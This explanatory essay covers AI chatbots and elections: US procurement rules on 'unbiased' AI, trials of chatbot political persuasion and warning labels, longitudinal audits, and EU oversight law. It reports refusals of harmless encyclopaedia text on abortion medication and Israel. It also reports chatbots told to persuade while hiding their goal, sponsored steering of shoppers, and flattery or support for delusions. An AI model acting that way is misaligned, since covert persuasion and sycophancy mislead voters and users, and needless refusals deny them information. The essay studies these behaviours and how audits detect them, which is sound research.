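*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July, tells US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle forbids models to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One example the order gives of biased output is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

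In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask vendors for their usage policy, a technical description of the model, instructions for users and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, and the guidance suggests pairs of political prompts as one such test. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

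The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the March 2026 draft required vendors to make commercial efforts to comply with the principles, while the June draft required them to "ensure" compliance. After companies objected, the final version dropped the ban on partisan judgements and nearly all mention of the principles. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content".

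The Pentagon followed the order more closely. Its memo of 20 October 2026 provides contract templates for enforcing both principles and states that compliance is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

Supporters of the order can argue that a government should not pay for tools that distort facts, and that rules for government purchases interfere less with free speech than a law covering every chatbot would. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing system prompts and evaluations, so the government does not have to set an official answer to every political question. Such disclosure would expose an instruction like the one that made Grok bring up South Africa.

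Hickok's main objection in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) is weak enforcement. Vendors evaluate themselves, user complaints go to the vendor, and agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok also notes that the government kept expanding its use of Grok despite the chatbot's record of inflammatory answers. The GSA's right to run its own tests partly answers this objection but raises another. The June draft of the clause let the government keep its benchmarks secret until it took action against a vendor, and the final version allows tests for any factor the government chooses. A party in power could use that freedom to define its own views as neutral. The order's only example of a dogma is DEI, which suggests that its drafters were concerned about left-leaning bias.

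The rules cover models that agencies buy, so they affect the answers voters get only if a company trains its public chatbot to the same standard. The order does not require agencies to publish test results, so such a change would be hard to trace.

### What balanced answers do to voters

A balanced answer can still change people's minds. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants discussed obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that liberals usually support, people of both parties who talked to the conservative chatbot had about four times the odds of a more conservative shift as those who talked to the neutral one.

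The liberal chatbot had no additional effect on those topics because the neutral one had already moved supporters of both parties in a liberal direction. The neutral chatbot may have leaned left without instructions, or an ordinary description of the topics may have made them sound appealing. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot separate these explanations from the effect of answering the same question twice.

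In the other task, participants acted as a mayor, divided money among four services, discussed their plan with the chatbot, and then revised it. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot opposed their party.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
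| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These are large shifts for one conversation, but the participants had no real budget at stake and answered immediately. Nearly half asked the chatbot for its opinion of their plan, which leaves more room for influence than a question about facts.

One-sided instructions also mattered in other trials. In a smaller test before their stealth experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues found that people viewed social media more favourably after talking to a chatbot told to present it positively than after talking to one told to weigh the pros and cons. Aldahoul and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning models moved opinions detectably apart only when told to argue. Requiring chatbots not to argue for a side unasked would therefore probably protect voters more than requiring the removal of a slight lean from their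 ordinary answers.

The same information also affects people differently depending on what they already know. Suppose a voter knows every common argument for the sitting mayor and none for the challenger, and each new argument moves her preference by one point. An answer that gives three common arguments for each candidate moves her three points towards the challenger. The answer is balanced, and the shift may be reasonable because she has learned something relevant. A balance requirement should therefore not aim for answers that change nobody's vote.

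### What a score of 95% can hide

Anthropic's score gives every topic the same weight. A model that favoured one side in all nine kinds of request on seven topics would fail 63 of the 1,350 pairs and still score 95%. If those seven included immigration, abortion and the economy, voters would encounter the slant far more than 5% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that a better test might weight topics by their importance to the public. The score also doesn't show which side the failures favour, so failures that all favour one party lower it as much as failures split evenly between the parties.

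The paired prompts also fix the subject in advance, whereas a voter may ask an open question, such as what the election is about. A chatbot could then describe both parties' healthcare plans fairly but never mention immigration, which would help the party that voters trust more on healthcare. The choice of statements in a voting advice application can favour a party in the same way. An answer can also compare two candidates fairly but omit a third.

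A score also applies only to the version of the model that the company tested. Anthropic's standards for political answers apply on its own platforms, but businesses that build products on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A voter could therefore use a chatbot that openly takes a side, even though the underlying model scored 95%.

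## Warning voters

Balance tests on a company's model do little for a voter whose chatbot has instructions to take a side. A warning doesn't change the chatbot's answers, but it can tell users beforehand that they are talking to a machine, that it may be biased, or that someone has told it to persuade them. Trials published in 2026 show that the choice of message matters a great deal, but they measured opinions on policies, judgements of campaigns and shopping choices, not voting intentions.

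### Knowing that the speaker is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a trial of AI notices with 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had persuaded many people in an earlier experiment. Without a notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale. When participants saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout, it rose by 13.1 points.

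The notice probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

Readers of a written message are less likely to know who wrote it. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the text, some saw one naming a human policy expert as the author, and some saw no label. Only 31% of the unlabelled group thought an AI was the author, so the AI label gave people new information, and nearly everyone believed it. But the arguments shifted participants' views by about 10 points on average, and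 the AI label changed that shift by only 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. The word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust of AI.

The evidence on conversations is less consistent. The paper on the British trial cites a study in which a chatbot was about equally persuasive whether people thought it was an AI or a human. But the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of 554 people in which talking to a language model weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a person. Overall, knowing that the speaker is a machine seems to make its arguments only slightly less persuasive, if at all.

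Labels work better on images than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Someone who learns that a photograph is artificial has reason to doubt that the event it shows happened, whereas an argument about rent control may be equally good whoever wrote it.

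People judge a campaign more harshly for using AI. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons named an issue they cared about, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The campaign would use either a human or a chatbot, and aimed either to inform or to persuade. On seven-point scales, participants in both countries rated contact by a chatbot nearly 0.6 points less acceptable than contact by a human. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point worse, but were just as willing to take part in the conversation.

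When the contact aimed to persuade participants, their sense that it threatened their freedom to hold their own opinion rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points, while the use of a chatbot raised it by only 0.2 to 0.3. Participants only read descriptions, so the experiment measured how they judged the campaign, not whether its arguments would have persuaded them.

### Knowing that it is trying to persuade

A third group in the British trial saw the "AI-generated" label together with the chatbot's instructions. The card read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the chatbot would defend. Participants were also told that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal. In this group, support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, half as much as without a notice. The disclosure was estimated to reduce the chatbot's effect for all 60 policies.

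Such a card requires someone to know the instructions and publish them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a general warning that does not. Participants read that language models make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that people can prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that the models may present information selectively.

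In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle. Some participants in the second experiment also read which side the chatbot was instructed to argue for.

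Across both experiments, warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. The general warning alone reduced it by 46%. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, and the version that also named the chatbot's side reduced it by 3.5 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either version.

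The reduction looks smaller in points. Unwarned participants moved 8.4 points on average, so half of that would be about 4, but Orchinik and Rand's pooled estimate of the reduction was only 2.1. The two calculations weight the experiments and topics differently. The percentage may also understate the protection. Participants who happened to give an unusually extreme answer at first would tend to give a more moderate one later, which would look like persuasion because the chatbot was arguing against their first answer. A warning cannot prevent this drift, so it may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion.

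### Knowing which party it favours

Politicians already issue warnings of another kind when they accuse chatbots of favouring the other party. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such accusations on 2,144 Americans. All participants held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation.

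Before the conversation, one group read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Democrats read about a conservative skew and Republicans about a liberal one. Another group also read about political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. Altman has given money to both sides, so the information about him was true in both versions.

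Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people warned about the training data and by 0.86 among those also warned about Altman. Among people who had held the view strongly, 34% of those who got no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22% of those who got the stronger warning. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, although the warnings described the same model in opposite ways. A politician could therefore make a chatbot less convincing to supporters by calling it biased, whether or not the accusation is fair.

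### Why a motive matters

DiGiuseppe and Robison also showed one group an even-handed notice. It explained that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The notice, which resembles the line "AI can make mistakes" that many chatbots display, had no detectable effect. In an earlier version of the article, the difference from no notice was 0.017 standard deviations, compared with 0.223 for the strongest warning.

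| What people learned before the conversation | Trial | Change in persuasion compared with no notice |
|---|---|---|
| They are talking to an AI | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | None detectable |
| AI may be biased in some direction | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detectable |
| Its training data lean against their party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −28% |
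| People can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | −46% |
| This chatbot has instructions to change their opinion, shown in full | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | −50% |

The trials used different models, topics and countries, so small differences between rows mean little. But the notices that worked pointed to a motive people could suspect, while those that had no effect did not. Psychologists use the term "persuasion knowledge" for our awareness of other people's attempts to influence us. Someone who recognises such an attempt has a reason to discount the claims, ask what the speaker has left out, and think of counterarguments. The alerts on biased search results also named the favoured candidate, which gave people something specific to correct for.

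Participants' responses fit this explanation. British participants who had seen the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more than the others did. They wrote slightly more messages than people without a notice and were no angrier. In the American trial, people who read the strongest accusation also wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped listening. In the British trial, however, the researchers asked about arguing back only after asking for opinions, so they cannot prove that counterarguing caused the smaller shift.

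Telling people that a chatbot has a motive to persuade them does not always protect them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot steered people towards the sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% using an ordinary search page. With an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% still did, and the difference could be due to chance. The drop was about 6 points, while the chatbot's steering had raised the share about 41 points above the 20% expected from random choice.

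People choosing a book have no earlier opinion to defend, and a book can be worth reading even if someone paid to promote it. A voter who has never heard of either candidate for county judge may be more like a book buyer than like someone with a firm view on the death penalty. If so, warnings might be least effective in the local races where chatbots probably have the most influence, but no trial has tested this.

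Warnings also failed in an experiment on writing assistants that The Transmitter describes. Participants wrote essays on topics such as the death penalty while the software suggested ways to finish their sentences that all favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards the suggestions even when the researchers had warned them beforehand. People who accept a suggestion make the argument in their own essay, so they may not see it as something to argue against.

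### The cost to accurate answers

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's trial, the chatbot defended the mainstream view of economists, so the warned participants kept more of their mistaken beliefs. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their views again, and their trust in chatbots fell by 0.10 standard deviations. A warning that makes people doubt propaganda can also make them doubt a correct explanation of a ballot measure.

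Orchinik and Rand found less damage. Their warnings lowered trust in generative AI by 0.8 points out of 100, which is too little to distinguish from zero. But they measured this with a general question about trust, asked in the same session as the warning. Every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade, so they could not test whether warned people would also learn less from a chatbot that gave accurate, balanced answers. They suggest studying this in future research.

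In a trial on health information reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people either the usual short disclaimer or cards explaining the risks of chatbots in detail. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations but made people no more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot. Only people who knew more about AI gained confidence. Those who knew less lost the most trust, so a detailed warning might drive them away from good answers as well as bad ones.

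The harm from a warning depends on how many people see it without needing it. Suppose 100 voters ask chatbots about an election, and 95 get honest answers while 5 get answers from a chatbot instructed to persuade them. If a universal warning halved the effect of every answer, it would halve the chatbot's influence on those 5 voters, but also halve what the other 95 learned. The actual loss may be much smaller, since the effect of warnings on accurate answers is unknown. Showing a disclosure only on chatbots instructed to persuade would avoid this loss.

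### Voters who never see the warning

A campaign has little reason to disclose such instructions. In the British trial, disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, made participants find the campaign's methods less acceptable, and led them to support stronger penalties against it. The researchers therefore want disclosure to be mandatory and verifiable. They suggest following the EU's rules on political advertising, which already require advertisers to identify political advertisements and name their sponsors. Article 50 of the AI Act requires only that people be told they are talking to an AI, and telling them this made no difference in the trial.

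Even a binding rule would be hard to enforce against a foreign government or a campaign that texts voters using its own model. It would also fail to reveal hidden instructions like those tested in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, because an operator who wants to conceal an argument will not disclose it.

An election authority, school or newspaper could issue a general warning, so it does not depend on the operator's honesty. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that it might work nearly as well as naming the chatbot's side. But it would reach only some voters. If two in five users read a warning that halves persuasion, the total effect falls by a fifth. In the British trial, participants could not continue until the card had been on screen for at least 10 seconds, but a real user could dismiss it at once.

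The warnings' effect may also wear off. The trials measured opinions straight after a single conversation, so it is unclear whether someone who reads a warning in September will remember it in November. Repeating the warning at the start of every chat could lead people to ignore it, as they learn to do with other messages they see constantly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a 2016 paper on computer security warnings titled *From Warning to Wallpaper*.

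Teaching people to resist persuasion beforehand might protect them for longer than a warning. Inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961, exposes people to weakened versions of an argument so that they can practise resisting it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that an interactive tutorial made people harder for AI to persuade by having them play the part of a language model during its training. But a tutorial takes more effort than a warning, and the people who volunteer for one may already be the most careful users.

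## Auditing chatbots before and during elections

Auditors, posing as many comparable users, ask a chatbot the same questions and measure whether its answers mislead voters or favour a party. Audits do not depend on voters reading warnings or operators making truthful disclosures. The Dutch data protection authority's test was an audit of this kind. The companies' balance scores also come from such audits, but the companies choose the questions.

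### How an audit works

Suppose an election authority wants to know whether a chatbot recommends Party A more often to older voters than to younger ones with the same views. It could proceed in six steps:

1. **Define the voters and questions.** The auditors write profiles that resemble the electorate and questions that voters really ask, including difficult ones. *Polistemics* (2026), a test of three models on the 2025 German and Dutch elections, found high average scores that hid failures when the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory.
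2. **Vary one attribute at a time.** Each profile has two versions that differ only in age. If the older voters also had more conservative views, either difference could explain the answers.
3. **Repeat each prompt.** The same prompt can produce different answers. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked Gemini identical questions twice in a row. In almost 4% of cases it rated a presidential action as beneficial once and harmful the other time.
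4. **Fix a reference.** This could be official party positions, the election rules or, here, the answers to the younger voters. De la Fuente and colleagues had seven analysts grade replies against their prepared answers and check a sample of 300 a second time.
5. **Compute the difference.** If the chatbot names Party A in 30% of answers to younger voters and 35% of answers to older ones, the gap is 5 points. The auditors must then work out whether chance could have produced it.
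6. **Repeat the test over time.** Asking the same questions every day or week reveals when the answers change.

### How many answers an audit needs

The smaller the difference, the more answers auditors need to detect it. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

answers per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the party's shares in the two groups. The number 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise from 30% to 35%, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.2275 = 0.4375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 175, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,375.

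| Party's share in the two groups | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | About 350 |
| 30% and 35% | About 1,375 |
| 30% and 32% | About 8,400 |

The formula treats every answer as independent. Auditors who question a chatbot 25 times with each of 55 voter profiles get 1,375 answers, but if the chatbot nearly always tells the same profile the same thing, those answers give little more information than 55 would. Using 275 profiles five times each would be better, and five repeats would still show how much the answers to one profile vary.

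Testing many attributes also requires more answers. An audit that makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level will raise one false alarm on average, even if the chatbot treats everyone alike. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% per comparison removes most false alarms but increases the number of answers needed to about 2,600 per group.

Many audits are much smaller. De la Fuente and colleagues graded 150 English answers from each model to ordinary voting questions. Grok scored 5 points higher than Meta's Muse Spark, but with samples of that size the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way. The results therefore don't show which of the two is more accurate, though GPT-5.5 was clearly better than both.

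### Daily questions during the 2024 campaign

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) queried 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". The models gave more than 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

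The design helps separate changes in the models from changes in the news. The campaign should not have affected the answers to 158 of the questions, which covered matters such as how the election process works or how a candidate had voted before 2024. The other 415 covered matters that could change, such as polls and recent events. Eight of the models had no web access, so any lasting change in their answers had to come from the company running the model.

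To compare the answers, the researchers converted each one into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to the same prompt. Answers shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October shift coincided with OpenAI's switch to a newer version of GPT-4o. The other two have no known cause, although the one on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models at once. Answers also fluctuated from day to day, even with the setting that should make them repeatable.

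The shifts were mild. When asked about the vote by gender before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically explained that it could not predict the result. Afterwards it opened with an apology and called any such figures speculative. Both before and after, it failed to recognise Harris as the nominee, although the Democrats had nominated her on 5 August. The measure detects changes in wording but not whether the new wording favours a candidate, so auditors still have to read or grade the answers.

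Indirect questions can get around a model's refusal to predict an election winner. Many models that refused still predicted how voters would answer exit polls. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of Trump voters, 40% of Harris voters and 58% of all voters will call the economy bad. If everyone votes for one of the two, these figures are consistent only if Trump gets 45% of the vote, because 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 40 = 58. Cen and colleagues found that the implied winner changed from one exit poll question to another, so the models had no consistent underlying forecast.

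The queries cost about $45,000, of which research credits from OpenAI and Google covered $11,300. To save money, the researchers cut each answer off after about 100 words, which often stopped the models with web search before they had answered the question. They also didn't test the apps that voters use. The apps limited the number of messages, and personalisation was hard to switch off, so the researchers would have needed new accounts every day.

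### Repeated audits since 2025

*Changing Tunes* put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models mostly stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. They also hedged more over time.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracks what models refuse to discuss. Its system, AI Watchman, asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Repeating an encyclopaedia entry should be harmless, so a refusal suggests that a company's content rules have blocked it. GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel rose substantially in August 2025. In early September GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on the subject. OpenAI had announced neither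 change, and the timing alone is not enough to conclude that the news caused them.

Metaxa and Engler (2026) report in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that the abortion refusals returned to their usual level a week later. Metaxa helped build the system. A single audit during the week of increased refusals would have recorded them as normal for GPT-5, and a single audit in October would have missed them.

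Vasilyev's test is closer to what voters see because he used the consumer apps. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked a Mistral chatbot, a Gemini one and three configurations of Claude to score 40 actions of the last four presidential administrations from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on Americans. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. Their agreement doesn't make the scores correct, and Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, helped choose the actions.

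Scores from the same chatbot 25 days apart usually differed less than scores from two companies' chatbots on the same day. But Vasilyev also found three changes that left little or no trace in the apps:

| Chatbot | Period in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days between 18 and 24 September | It reported a later knowledge cutoff, wrote comments about 16% longer and gave neutral scores about twice as often |
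| Mistral | From 27 September | Its scores moved towards zero, from an average size of 3.2 to 2.5, and its confidence fell by about a point out of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Neutral scores rose to 8% or 14%, depending on the setting, from between 0.2% and 2.5% |

Mistral had moved the account to a redesigned service, and the main visible sign was a renamed option. Vasilyev doesn't know what happened to Opus 5. Anthropic's published system prompt for the model did not change during the episode, which ended the day the company released Opus 5.5. Auditors who tested Opus 5 only on those five days would have described a more cautious chatbot than the one voters used the following week.

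### What an audit can miss

Hidden instructions can influence voters only through a chatbot's answers, so auditors can in principle detect them without seeing the system prompt. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, the chatbot mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations. Auditors who held 100 typical conversations would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). They would still have had to recognise it as deliberate, which is hard without an unmodified version of the chatbot for comparison. An operator could also limit an instruction to one county or to the last three days of a campaign, and an audit done elsewhere or earlier would miss it.

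Memory is harder to test. Auditors usually start with a blank account, but since 2024 ChatGPT and most of its rivals have added features that store details about users and their past conversations. Timoneda found that when a user had revealed a view on abortion, Grok's later answer about gun control also followed that view, but the other five systems' answers did not. This happened within a single conversation, but a stored memory could carry the same clue into a chat weeks later. Auditors can build up histories in test accounts, which takes time, or ask volunteers for their real conversations, in which case the volunteers give up some privacy and auditors can no longer vary one attribute at a time.

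Many audits query models through an API, but models can behave differently in the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 long conversations with ChatGPT about subjects such as conspiracy theories and delusions, half in the app and half through API versions that OpenAI provides to reproduce the app's behaviour. With GPT-4o, the API version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or support for delusions, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and the app did slightly worse, so auditors cannot apply a fixed correction to API results.

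The conversations were not about elections, and there were only 14 for each combination of model and access method. But Cen and colleagues also used APIs for their tests, as did de la Fuente and colleagues for most of theirs. Kirgis and colleagues also found that one API model's behaviour reversed completely within two months.

Nobody knows how long an audit's result will stay valid. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that companies reserve the right to replace or remove the model behind a name, and that earlier results don't show when this has happened. Auditors can't always go back to check. Timoneda could no longer query Grok 3 after finding large differences between it and Grok 4.3. Auditors should therefore save every answer with its date and test again shortly before voting begins.

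### Whether companies change their answers

The clearest change in the election tests was that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief much less often after the *Washington Post* contacted OpenAI. This is only one before-and-after comparison, and OpenAI could have changed its search for another reason. In Brazil, by contrast, even a legal ban on ranking candidates had little visible effect on most chatbots.

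Audits of other technologies have a longer record. Dai and colleagues cite the Gender Shades project, whose repeated tests helped companies reduce, but not eliminate, facial recognition errors on darker skin. Repeated investigations of Facebook's housing advertisements found continuing violations of anti-discrimination law. A first audit may therefore draw attention to a problem, but a later one is needed to check whether the company has fixed it.

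Auditors could measure the effect of their reports by reporting a random half of the errors they find and retesting all of them a month later. If the reported errors disappear more often than the others, the reports probably caused the difference. If only reported errors disappear, the company probably corrected individual answers without fixing their cause.

### European rules and access for outsiders

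Most outside auditors can test only what any user or paying developer can reach. Four sets of EU rules apply to chatbots and elections, but they give outsiders very different access:

| Rules | What they cover | Status in December 2026 | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | AI systems intended to influence votes | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 | Basic details in a public register |
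| AI Act, general-purpose models | Models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini | The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Only experts the Commission appoints |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, including ChatGPT's search function | OpenAI must comply by January 2027 | Company data for vetted researchers, public data for others |
| Political advertising regulation | Political messages, usually paid for or produced by campaigns | In full application since 10 October 2025 | Information about advertisements on request |

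The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign. Providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The amendment took effect on 27 July.

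The high-risk category depends on a system's intended use, so it would probably include a campaign's persuasive chatbot but not ChatGPT. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, draft Commission guidance lets a company keep a multi-purpose system outside the high-risk rules if its documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. A general chatbot could therefore fall outside these rules even if its ordinary answers favour one party.

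The Commission's powers over general-purpose models do not depend on that category. It can demand information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The Commission could use these powers to obtain system prompts and training records that outside tests can't reach, but universities and newspapers don't have the same powers.

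The Digital Services Act does more for independent researchers. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including those to electoral processes, and pay for independent audits of its compliance. These duties come too late for the 2026 elections.

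Researchers can apply for vetted access to company data to study these risks. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch already uses this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Researchers without vetting, including those at nonprofits, have a right only to data that is public on the service, which may be of little use for chatbots because conversations are private.

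It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold, but ChatGPT answers many questions without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers may be able to obtain data on ChatGPT's answers about a candidate only when it searched the web.

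Under the political advertising regulation, journalists, vetted researchers, civil society groups and election observers can ask publishers who paid for a political advertisement and how much. The rules probably apply to a campaign's own chatbot, because they also cover messages that political actors produce in-house. They do not cover a ChatGPT answer that nobody commissioned, even if it strongly favours a party.
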